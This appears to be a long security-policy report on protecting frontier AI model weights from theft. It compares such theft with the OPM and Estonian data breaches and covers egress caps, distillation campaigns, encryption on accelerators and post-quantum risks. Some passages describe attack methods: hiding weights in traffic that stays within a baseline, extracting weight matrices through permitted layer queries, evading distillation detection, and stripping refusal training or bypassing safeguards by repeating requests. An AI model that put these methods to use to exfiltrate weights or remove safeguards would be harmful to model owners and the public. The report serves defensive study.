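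Enclave traffic is useful as a baseline only if it is regular. A model that answers the company's researchers produces a fairly steady flow of text, but a new training run or experiment can change the pattern overnight. The company could require teams to register such changes in advance, so that monitoring staff can compare actual traffic with what was planned. Before the enclave opens, the company should also write down what normal traffic ought to look like. If it instead treats the first few months of traffic as normal, the baseline will include the activity of any intruder who was there from the start.

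A thief who knows the baseline can try to stay within it. He might hide small pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers over time, so that neither their size nor their destination would trigger the alarm. An egress limit would still slow him down because it applies to every transfer, suspicious or not. Carrying a disk out of the building creates no network traffic, so the company also has to count its disks.

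## How much data must leave before the theft is worth anything

Someone who steals a population register gains from the first record he copies. A single clearance file showing that an official is deep in debt gives a foreign intelligence service a person to approach. Half a register is worth about half as much as all of it, or more if the thief takes the most interesting people first. Model weights mostly can't be divided this way. Each word a model writes depends on calculations that run through the whole network, so a thief with a tenth of the weight file has nothing he can run.

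A thief with nearly all of a model's weights might be able to repair the gaps, much as engineers shrink models by deleting some of the weights and training the rest a little further. He would still need most of the file. An AI company that notices a theft halfway through can therefore still keep him from getting a working model, whereas the owner of a register of 50 million people has by then lost 25 million records.

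### Size divided by rate

The time a thief needs to send a file out of a network is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. Engineers give file sizes in bytes and connection speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits.

Suppose a register holds 50 million records of 200 bytes each, enough for a name, a date of birth, an address and an ID number. That is 10 gigabytes. At 10 megabits per second, slower than most home broadband, copying it takes about 2.2 hours. A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes if each weight needs two bytes, and copying it at the same rate takes 18.5 days.

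| Stolen data | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 200 bytes | Under a thousandth of a second | Under two thousandths of a second |
| Register of 50 million records | 10 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Model of one trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| The same model at four bits per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days | 46 days |

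These figures are illustrative, but the size of the register is realistic. The databases that someone sent to the Bulgarian press in 2019 totaled about 11 gigabytes. The last row assumes that the thief compresses the weights by storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen. This cuts the transfer time to a quarter, but the lower precision usually makes the model slightly worse. The thief has to compress the weights before sending them, so he needs to run his own program where they are stored. A weight enclave that runs only approved code would make that harder.

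Size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two assets. If the register also held a 100-kilobyte photograph of each person, it would come to about 5 terabytes, more than twice the size of the model. A thief caught after copying for one day at 10 megabits per second would still have about a million of the photographs, or about 5 per cent of the model.

Slow transfers protect weights only if somebody finds the thief before he finishes. The second intruder at OPM was discovered 286 days after he began copying background files. In that time, a thief copying at 1 megabit per second could take the full 2 terabytes of weights with 101 days to spare.

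### A cap that needs no alarm

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues proposes a hardware-enforced limit on all data leaving a weight enclave. An intruder who gains administrator access can change a software limit, but can't speed up a slow physical link from inside the network.

The limit would also slow a thief whose activity went undetected, as the thefts at OPM and Equifax did at first. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat it as the measure that bounds the loss when detection fails or an attacker gets around every other defence. They would also add monitoring, including tracking how much bandwidth each activity uses and searching for data hidden inside other data.

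The draft leaves the rate to each company, which should choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". The intrusions into government systems suggest how long those time scales should be. The company would need a cap below about 135 kilobits per second to keep a thief from removing the 500-gigabyte version of the model in 343 days, the second OPM intruder's full dwell time. The cap would have to be below about 42 kilobits per second to prevent this for three years, as long as intruders spent in South Korea's Onnara system. By then the stolen model might have lost much of its value.

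The thief has to share the link with legitimate traffic. If ordinary work uses 80 per cent of a 1-megabit-per-second cap and he wants nobody to notice a slowdown, he has only 200 kilobits per second left, and the compressed model takes about 230 days to copy out instead of 46. The company benefits only if it keeps the cap close to what its work needs.

It also has to count the total data leaving through all exits. If ten enclaves hold the same model, an intruder who controls a machine in each can send a different tenth of the file from every enclave and finish in a tenth of the time. The US government's catalogue of controls, on which the draft builds, calls for regular exfiltration tests. Such a test could time how long a dummy file takes to leave when every route is used at once.

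### Whether ordinary work fits under the cap

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the protected models are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They write that the company needs other controls if that assumption is false.

The assumption is reasonable for a model that answers a few hundred researchers. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so a cap of 1 megabit per second allows about 31,000 tokens, or 23,000 words, every second, which is more than any research staff could read. But a company that automates its research will have AI agents writing for other programs. If 10,000 agents each produce 50 tokens a second, their output needs 16 megabits per second, and a thief could copy out the 2-terabyte model over a link of that size in under 12 days.

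A cap on outgoing data would protect a popular chatbot far less well. At the same speed per person, sending answers to a million people at once would require about 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to carry the weights out in less than three hours. The company could cap each server separately, but an intruder who controlled many servers could combine their allowances, as he could with the ten enclaves.

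The draft suggests several ways to reduce the output of a model used internally. The company could move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or summarise results there before sending them out. It could also remove thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If nine-tenths of the agents' text were thinking, removing it would cut their output from 16 megabits per second to 1.6, and the thief would need 116 days instead of 12. The strongest model could also write only a general plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

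Training across several data centres is much harder to fit under a cap. In the usual method, each site calculates a correction for every parameter and sends the corrections to the others, so a single exchange can be about as large as the model. To exchange 2 terabytes once a day, a site would need a link of about 185 megabits per second. Any cap that allows this would also let a thief take the whole model in a day. Compressing the corrections would allow a lower cap, but a thief can compress the weights too.

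The draft avoids this problem by requiring larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row.

### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as "preliminary" and lists them among more than 100 new security controls. Most of the other controls followed established practice at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considered the limits more experimental.

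Unlike the hard cap in the SL5 draft, the 2025 version relied partly on detection. Unusual bandwidth use would alert security systems, which could then block the traffic. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it expected to reach limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also reported that setting any limit had an immediate benefit, because staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, and this improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks.

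In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable controls on its weights, starting with limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It claimed that these limits made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, but not that they prevented it. It didn't give the permitted rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

The egress limits were still among Anthropic's ten listed controls in August 2026, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Anthropic had redacted caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six, so the egress limits may be among them. Throughout this period, the company treated state attackers with new methods as outside what these protections were meant to stop, and in August it added that no frontier developer could stop them yet.

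In 2025, Anthropic described egress limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection. In a May 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. But in October it reported that it had built prototype isolated environments for some of its main work and run tasks in them to measure the loss of productivity. It also reported that it had begun putting the necessary controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

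This is a real improvement on May, but it is less than an air gap around the weights. The update doesn't quantify the lost productivity. Running a finished model in isolation is easier than training one that way.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a candidate project from February 2026 in which all work with its models, even internal research and training, would go through interfaces and nobody would handle raw weights. Fewer systems would then need to move large files, which would make a low cap easier to work under. Anthropic instead chose the isolated prototype and a way to verify that a model's output came from a particular set of weights.

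### Estonia's ID photographs

An egress limit gives little protection to anything that is valuable in small pieces. In July 2021 someone downloaded 286,438 ID photographs of people in Estonia by requesting them one at a time through a service that let people download their own photograph. He did not break into the database that held them. The source is RIA's *The Police and Border Guard Board and the Information System Authority stopped* (2021), a statement by the government agency that ran the service.

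For each photograph, the attacker needed the person's name and personal identification code, which anyone can look up in public registers. He used them to forge a digital certificate for that person. The service was supposed to check requests against five subsystems, but because of a flaw several years old, one of RIA's applications did not check them thoroughly enough, and the service treated each request as coming from the person in the photograph.

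He also avoided drawing attention to any one computer. ERR News' *Hacker downloads close to 300,000 personal ID photos* reports that he sent the requests through a network of infected machines, using about 9,000 internet addresses in Estonia and abroad. Each address received an average of 32 photographs, so a per-address limit would have had to be very strict to stop him.

The volume of queries exposed the theft. On 16 July SK ID Solutions, which issues Estonia's digital certificates, told RIA about an unusual number of queries. RIA identified the mass download on 21 July and closed the service, and two days later the police arrested a suspect in Tallinn. They found the photographs in his possession and had no reason to think he had passed them on.

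Capping the whole service's outgoing data rate would have reduced the loss without preventing it. Suppose each photograph took up 50 kilobytes and the service could send only 100 kilobits per second. In the five days between the warning and the closure, the attacker could still have taken about 108,000 photographs, and his downloads would have delayed people requesting their own.

Estonia's practice of keeping different kinds of personal data in separate databases was more useful. RIA said this was why the attacker got photographs but none of the more sensitive data in people's identity documents.

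### Distillation through permitted questions

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, resembles the Estonian download because the attacker makes many small requests of the kind the service exists to answer. A limit on outgoing data that was low enough to stop this would also block the owner's customers.

A theft can be worth something even if little data leaves. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make the attacker's model better at coding, cyberattacks or biology. If the average transcript were 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would total 1 gigabyte, a two-thousandth of the size of the 2-terabyte model, and would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second cap in 2.2 hours.

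In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on a much larger scale. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Even ten billion tokens would be only about 40 gigabytes of text.

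The advisory describes several ways of getting the answers. Some requests went directly to the American companies' interfaces, and others went through cloud providers or resellers whose systems hide who the user is. A grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" helped the companies collecting the answers get around bans on users in China. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another automatically. Like the 9,000 addresses in Estonia, these methods spread a large number of requests across many sources, so that no single source stood out.

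The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but that evidence is weak because token counts don't measure how much the collected data contributed to a finished model. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies allege that DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a source, which came out only in September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. Later versions of V3 might explain part of this, but the errors or gaps make the account of individual models less reliable than the general finding that large-scale distillation took place.

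A company that distils a model has to pay for its own training and gets only an imitation, which may be much weaker where the company collected few examples. A thief with the weights has the original, including abilities that the owner's interface blocks. Egress limits are therefore still useful, because distillation can't fully replace the weights.

The owner can look for suspicious patterns of use and make the answers less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, since each may see only a small part of a campaign. They also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. That could harm customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. The agencies also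 report that some of the Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such measures.

Anthropic shows customers a summary of a model's thinking instead of the full text. For its Fable 5 model, it also has a smaller model paraphrase much of what Fable writes between uses of software tools. rud.is reports that Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

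Better defences against distillation also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive, as Anthropic acknowledged in its August report. A rival that can buy good training data from a reseller has less reason to risk a break-in, so if the company closes that route, it should expect more attempts to steal the weights.

### Ideas that fit on a screen

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, are even more divisible than identity records. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can convey some of them. A page of code takes up a few kilobytes and passes through a 1-megabit cap in a fraction of a second, while a conversation bypasses the cap entirely.

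These insights are also spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and researchers' memories, so a company can't put them all in an enclave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal them and propose five levels of protection, matched to the same five classes of attacker that RAND uses for weights. They leave each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting.

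They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. Estonia used the same principle to limit its losses. The lower levels mostly extend normal business practice. To defend against the most capable states, a company might need isolated buildings, thorough vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might require government support and years of preparation.

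This would disrupt research more than an egress limit does, because researchers make progress partly by sharing what they find. A company could reasonably protect its weights more strictly than most of its ideas, but it should not assume that protecting the weights also protects the ideas. Linwei Ding took Google's designs as PDF files, which are so small that a cap loose enough for normal work would not delay their theft much. Anthropic considered a project to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and give them extra protection, but it was not one of the two projects the company started in April 2026.

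### Disks and other ways around the limit

An egress limit applies only to the network. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a thief can fill it in about 67 minutes at 500 megabytes per second. An employee or a visiting technician could remove in one afternoon what would take 185 days to send over a 1-megabit-per-second link.

A hidden radio transmitter could bypass the capped link, so the draft SL5 standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from rooms with access to protected information. Staff would also have to remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment in those rooms.

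The draft's plan to send large transfers between enclaves on disks creates a physical risk. A disk may hold a complete model, and a thief who got both the disk and its encryption key would bypass the egress limit. Thiergart and colleagues require "appropriate physical safeguards" for these disks but don't specify them. A company could send the key separately and have two people accompany the disk.

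In 2025 Anthropic listed physical attacks, including office burglaries and the coercion of employees, among the ways someone might reach its weights. It did not concentrate on physical security in its isolated prototype because it gave other work priority. In October 2026 it added a goal for the physical security of data centres, which it considered more important now that it was building its own. Those data centres will hold thousands of disks, and some will fail every week. A failed disk returned to its manufacturer under warranty may still hold part of a model, so the company should destroy failed disks on site and record each one.

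## Why encryption did not stop attackers who had valid access

Encryption scrambles data so that a thief who copies it without the key cannot read it. After the OPM thefts, members of Congress asked why the agency had not encrypted its files. Officials answered that the intruder had valid credentials, so OPM's systems would have decrypted the files for him.

### Who holds the key

Encrypting data at rest, meaning data stored on a disk or backup tape, protects it from someone who steals the disk but not from someone who logs in. The computer that uses the disk usually holds the key, or fetches it from another machine at startup, and then automatically decrypts whatever its users open.

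Data in transit between two computers is encrypted with a temporary key that they agree on when they connect. Someone who taps the cable between them records only scrambled data, but an intruder on either computer can read the data because both computers have the key.

Data in use is data held in a computer's memory while a processor works on it. Most systems leave it unencrypted because processors normally need readable data, so whoever administers the machine can usually read it too. Some newer processors encrypt a protected area of memory with a key that stays inside the chip. There are also ways to calculate directly on encrypted data, but they make large calculations far slower.

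### The argument at the hearing

The House Oversight Committee's transcript of 16 June 2015 shows Chaffetz repeatedly asking Archuleta why OPM had not encrypted the files. She eventually answered that an intruder with proper credentials can often decrypt data, and that encryption was "not feasible to implement on networks that are too old".

Ozment, the Homeland Security official, explained the first reason further when Mark Walker, a Republican congressman, pressed the point. Ozment said that users have to be able to read the data, so an intruder with a user's credentials can read it too. Because the intruders at OPM had such credentials, he concluded that encryption would not have protected the data.

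Members of both parties criticized OPM for leaving data unencrypted. Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, got Archuleta to admit that OPM had not encrypted even Social Security numbers. Steve Russell, a Republican, called it "baffling" that an agency would leave data unencrypted because an attacker might manage to decrypt it. Encryption can be worth having even if it fails against some attackers, and OPM evidently agreed. Its 2016 budget request included money for database encryption, and Seymour, its chief information officer, testified that the agency had bought the tools and was installing them.

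The age of the systems was a more practical obstacle. Seymour said some were 25 to 30 years old and written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Such a program may reserve exactly nine characters for a Social Security number, and ordinary encryption produces a longer string of arbitrary bytes, which would not fit. Some methods turn nine digits into nine other digits, but OPM would still have had to find and change every program that needed the real number.

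### Which kinds of encryption would have helped

Ozment's answer is right about some kinds of encryption and too sweeping about others, because it depends on where the key is.

| What OPM could have encrypted | Where the key would be | What an intruder with a valid login could read |
|---|---|---|
| Whole disks | On the running server | Every file the account may open |
| The whole database | In the database software | Every record the account may query |
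| Selected fields, such as Social Security numbers | On a separate key server | Everything except those fields, unless the account may also use the key server |
| Files of closed investigations | Offline | None of those files |

Disk or database encryption would have done little against the second intruder, who had malware on a key database server and had reached the mainframe. The server would have decrypted the records for the intruder as it would for any other user.

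Encrypting selected fields would have been more useful. A database administrator can keep the database running without reading anyone's Social Security number, so OPM could have withheld the key to that field from administrators. An intruder with an administrator's password would then have copied the numbers in encrypted form. He could still have read them if he had also taken over the application that staff used to view them.

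A key server can also limit how many records it decrypts for each person. Suppose it had allowed each investigator 200 files a day, a figure chosen only for illustration. An intruder using one investigator's account would have needed about 270 years to read the files of all 19.7 million applicants. With 100 accounts he would have needed 2.7 years, and the key server would have recorded every request. The limit would not have stopped an intruder who could change the key server's settings.

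Ozment's argument therefore holds only if a user's credentials open the whole collection. A background investigator needs the files of the people he is investigating, not the files of everyone who has applied since the 1980s. Ozment did not say at the hearing whose credentials had opened the files, so it is hard to judge how much of the theft stricter encryption would have prevented.

Cummings raised a related measure, masking, which hides part of a record from people who don't need it. A clerk confirming someone's identity might see only the last four digits of a number. Security experts had told Cummings to assume that attackers were already inside the network, and masking limits what an attacker can see through a clerk's account.

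### Why a model's weights have to be readable somewhere

An AI company can keep old models and backup copies encrypted, as OPM could have done with its old files. But the chips that run a model use its weights to generate every word.

Those chips are accelerators, processors designed for the large multiplications that AI models need. Each group of accelerators sits in a host computer with an ordinary main processor and operating system. In a conventional setup, the host reads the encrypted weights from storage, decrypts them and copies them into the accelerators' memory. An intruder with an administrator's password for the host can read the decrypted weights as they pass through, just as the intruder at OPM would have been able to read encrypted files once the database server decrypted them.

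The company can avoid this by giving the key only to the accelerators and not to any employee. OPM could not have done the same because some of its users had to read the files.

### From storage to the chip and back

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose a design that works roughly as follows:

1. Each accelerator contains a secret key that gives it an identity and a secure place to store other keys.
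2. The accelerator proves which chip it is and what software it is running, a process called attestation. The company can make this a condition for sending it the key to the weights.
3. The weights travel from storage to the accelerator in encrypted form. The host passes them along but cannot read them.
4. The accelerator decrypts the weights in its own memory and blocks the host from that memory, whatever software the host is running.
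5. The accelerator runs only code that the company has signed. Otherwise an intruder could load a program that copied the decrypted weights back to the host.
6. A large model is spread over many accelerators, so they encrypt the data they send each other.
7. The accelerator encrypts its results before putting them anywhere the host can reach.

An intruder with the host's administrator password would get only encrypted weights, though he could still switch the machine off. To read the weights, he would have to find a flaw in an approved program, steal the key that signs the company's code, or get the key server to accept a chip he controls. Stolen credentials would still be dangerous if they belonged to one of the few people who manage those keys, so the draft requires two-party authorisation for key management.

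### What current chips cannot do

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators need the host's main processor to carry out the fourth and fifth steps. The AI company therefore has to trust two chips, often from different makers, and a flaw in the main processor could expose weights in the accelerator.

Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as a possible solution. Under this design, the owner does not have to trust the main processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its built-in software verifies each task and the order of the tasks. But Ascend-CC is still far from being a chip that companies can buy in large numbers.

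Chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks. This exclusion became more serious in 2025, when academic researchers showed that fairly cheap equipment, placed between a server's main processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such a key can forge attestation, making an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The attacker must first be able to open the server, which rules out most criminals but not a dishonest technician or an intelligence service with someone inside the data centre. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the parts of the accelerator that hold readable data.

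An intruder could extract data by combining permitted operations, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. Suppose researchers may send numbers into one layer of a model and read the output. Many layers include a step that multiplies a list of input numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, and returns *Wx*. If an intruder with this access sets the first number in *x* to 1 and all the others to 0, the output is the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second place returns the second column. After 10,000 such requests, he has copied a table with 10,000 columns, and the accelerator has run only approved code.

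Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the accelerator releases the results to someone entitled to them. An egress limit would slow it down, since the outputs together are as large as the table. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest restricting the accelerator to a few large programs that each combine many steps. The company would first check these programs for leaks, individually and in combination. It could do this without waiting for chip makers, but the programs would be harder to write, and the researchers in this example could no longer probe a single layer.

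### The December 2026 warning

These protections all assume that an attacker cannot break the encryption. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that the agencies did not say which systems were affected.

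Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so updating one product's software would not remove them. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. The findings are therefore worth stealing in their own right, and they presumably take up far less storage than a set of weights.

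The agencies want organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It replaces the public-key cryptography that computers use to agree on a key over a line others may be tapping, and to produce digital signatures. NSA (2022) had already warned that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, because those standards rest on different mathematics.

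There is also some doubt about the replacements. In separate research published a few days earlier, Anthropic had weakened the mathematical case for two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic described no practical attack but said it was somewhat less confident in both standards over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. An AI company should adopt the replacements, but in a way that lets it change methods again without rebuilding its systems.

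### Recorded transfers and stolen disks

The NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". A state that taps the link between two data centres can record an encrypted transfer of weights, including the messages the two ends used to agree on a key. If it later learns to break that key agreement, it can recover the key and decrypt the whole transfer. The company would see no unusual traffic, because the state copied a legitimate transfer. An egress limit that allowed the transfer would not prevent the copying.

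Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. This will protect new transfers but not those a state has already recorded. Companies should therefore upgrade the links that carry weights before most other systems, and send as few complete models over them as possible until then.

The draft SL5 standard specifies two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, but this is a weaker safeguard here than it appears. If both devices set up their keys with the same mathematical method, anyone who finds a way to break that method could defeat both, so the company should also make sure the methods differ.

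Stolen disks are probably safer than recorded transfers. Disk encryption normally uses a symmetric cipher, in which the same key scrambles and unscrambles the data. The post-quantum standards do not replace such ciphers, which suggests that the agencies are not worried about them, though they have not said so. But some systems encrypt the disk's key with a public-key method and store the result beside the data, so a thief who could break that method would get the key along with the disk. The company should keep the key on separate hardware instead.

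### Forged signatures

An attacker who could break digital signatures could forge the company's signature and make an accelerator run his own code, which could then send him the decrypted weights. If he could forge a chip maker's signature, he could also fake attestation. Old recordings would not help him, because he would have to forge the signature while the chips still accepted the old signature method. A company that replaces that method in time is safe from this attack.

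A chip's most basic signature check may be difficult to replace because it is often built into the hardware. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. AI companies could set the same condition for accelerators, which they order in very large numbers and may keep for years.

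## What can be revoked or replaced after a theft

A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, because the thief needs someone else's computer to accept it. A thief can use the information in a stolen clearance file without anyone accepting it, and that information stays as accurate as it was on the day of the theft. Stolen weights also keep working, but their capabilities become less rare as other developers catch up.

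### Estonia's ID cards

Estonians use their ID cards to log in to government and private websites and to sign documents. The chip in each card holds a secret key, and a digital certificate ties the matching public key to the cardholder's name. When someone logs in, the website sends the card a message to sign with the secret key, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate is still valid.

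On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers warned RIA, Estonia's information system authority, that the Infineon chips in the country's ID cards produced weak keys. Each card's public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the two primes can calculate the secret key. Working out the primes from the product should be practically impossible, but Infineon's software chose primes that followed a pattern, which greatly narrowed the search. An attacker with expensive computing equipment could in theory have impersonated a cardholder without touching the card. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

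The authorities had a software update ready on 25 October and suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November, 65 days after the warning. According to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), people could renew their certificates from their own computers or at police service points, including temporary ones in shopping centres. There were several technical problems in the first days. But according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), Estonians had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95 per cent of those in electronic use, by the end of March 2018. The government then permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, most of which nobody had used electronically for a year.

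RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw. Some misuse could have gone unnoticed, because an attacker with a cardholder's secret key would have looked like the cardholder. Still, the repair seems to have come before any theft.

Estonia could move this fast because of earlier design decisions, which RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) describes. It could already update cards remotely. It could also suspend certificates and restore service after an update, whereas other countries with the same chips revoked theirs. The cards contained several cryptographic libraries, so the update did not have to rely on the faulty one. However, Estonia had expected vendors or international notification systems to warn it of such flaws, and neither did.

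An AI company could prepare in the same way for the loss of its login and code-signing keys. It would need a second method already installed on its machines, a way to switch to it remotely, and another way for staff to log in during the change. It should also rehearse the switch, since Estonia's technical problems appeared only when many people began updating.

Issuing new keys does not protect files that a thief has already copied. This applies to encrypted weights, and to the documents that an attacker could have decrypted by exploiting the flaw in the Estonian cards.

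### Facts that stay true

After the thefts of 2014 and 2015, OPM could replace every password but not the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. An organisation that uses fingerprints to open doors can start asking for a card as well, but that does not protect an intelligence officer who travels under a false name and could be identified by their fingerprints.

The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution after the OPM breach, according to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* story. OPM held background check records for ordinary State Department employees but not for CIA officers, because the CIA did its own checks. China could therefore have compared the stolen records with the embassy's staff list and suspected anyone who was missing from the records. CNN (2015) reported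 that US officials had also concluded that National Security Agency and Defense Intelligence Agency staff in China were at risk of exposure.

The *Post*'s sources were unnamed and the CIA declined to comment, so its report is good evidence that the agency feared exposure but not that China identified anyone. Either way, the withdrawal would have harmed the CIA, because the agency lost people who knew Beijing and Chinese counterintelligence could have drawn conclusions from who left.

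James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the intelligence agencies did not know whose records the intruders had taken. He called the theft "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by ODNI, said that the data would remain useful to China until the people in it "age off", and that "There's no fixing it." An applicant who was 25 in 2014 could still be working for the government in 2054.

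OPM offered the victims free credit monitoring, which warns people when someone tries to borrow money in their name. This was a reasonable precaution because criminals might also have obtained the data. But US officials regarded the theft as espionage, and credit monitoring could not restore an officer's cover or stop a foreign intelligence service from using an official's debts to recruit him. A warning about how foreign recruiters approach people would have been more relevant to the main danger.

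### Why the owner cannot switch off stolen weights

A phone company can block a stolen phone because the phone has to connect to its network, but a model's weights are a file of numbers that a thief can run on computers with no outside connection. The owner could build a licence check into the software that runs the model, but the thief can use other software. A court order to delete the file would matter to a rival company but hardly to a foreign intelligence service.

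In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the same problem for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Once such a model is released, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. A stolen model may start with only one unauthorised owner, so the danger is smaller than if anyone could download it. But the thief can pass it on, and the real owner cannot stop him.

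Some of a model's safeguards are programs separate from its weights. A company may use one to screen questions and another to look for suspicious patterns across a customer's account. A thief who has only the weights doesn't have these programs, and would have no reason to run them anyway.

Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. In refusal training, a developer shows the model many harmful requests and adjusts the weights until the model reliably declines them. The thief can reverse this by training the model a little further on examples in which it answers such requests. This takes far less computing than the original training because the knowledge needed to answer is already in the weights. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights.

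The safeguards on some open-weight models are so weak that they barely need removing. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, by repeating the request a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports bypassing the safeguards of another Chinese model in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The paper comes from Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but a thief who had Claude's weights could turn those safeguards off.

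### The hardware a thief needs

To run a large model at a useful speed, the thief needs enough accelerators to hold all of its weights in memory. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but some open-weight models have published sizes. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, those parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would just fit on eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, all in a single server. At two bytes each, they would need 30 of these accelerators.

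States and many companies can easily afford a few such servers. Using the model is also cheap. In one of AISI's tests, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI estimated that one attempt with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $46 at the developer's prices.

A thief who wanted to run thousands of copies at once, such as to automate his own AI research, would need far more accelerators. A shortage of accelerators would limit how much he could do with the model, but he could still use it for a few important operations.

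### How long stolen weights stay ahead

Stolen weights lose much of their special value once anyone can download a model that is just as good. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how long that takes.

Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

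Others have found longer lags, particularly in cybersecurity:

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
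| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

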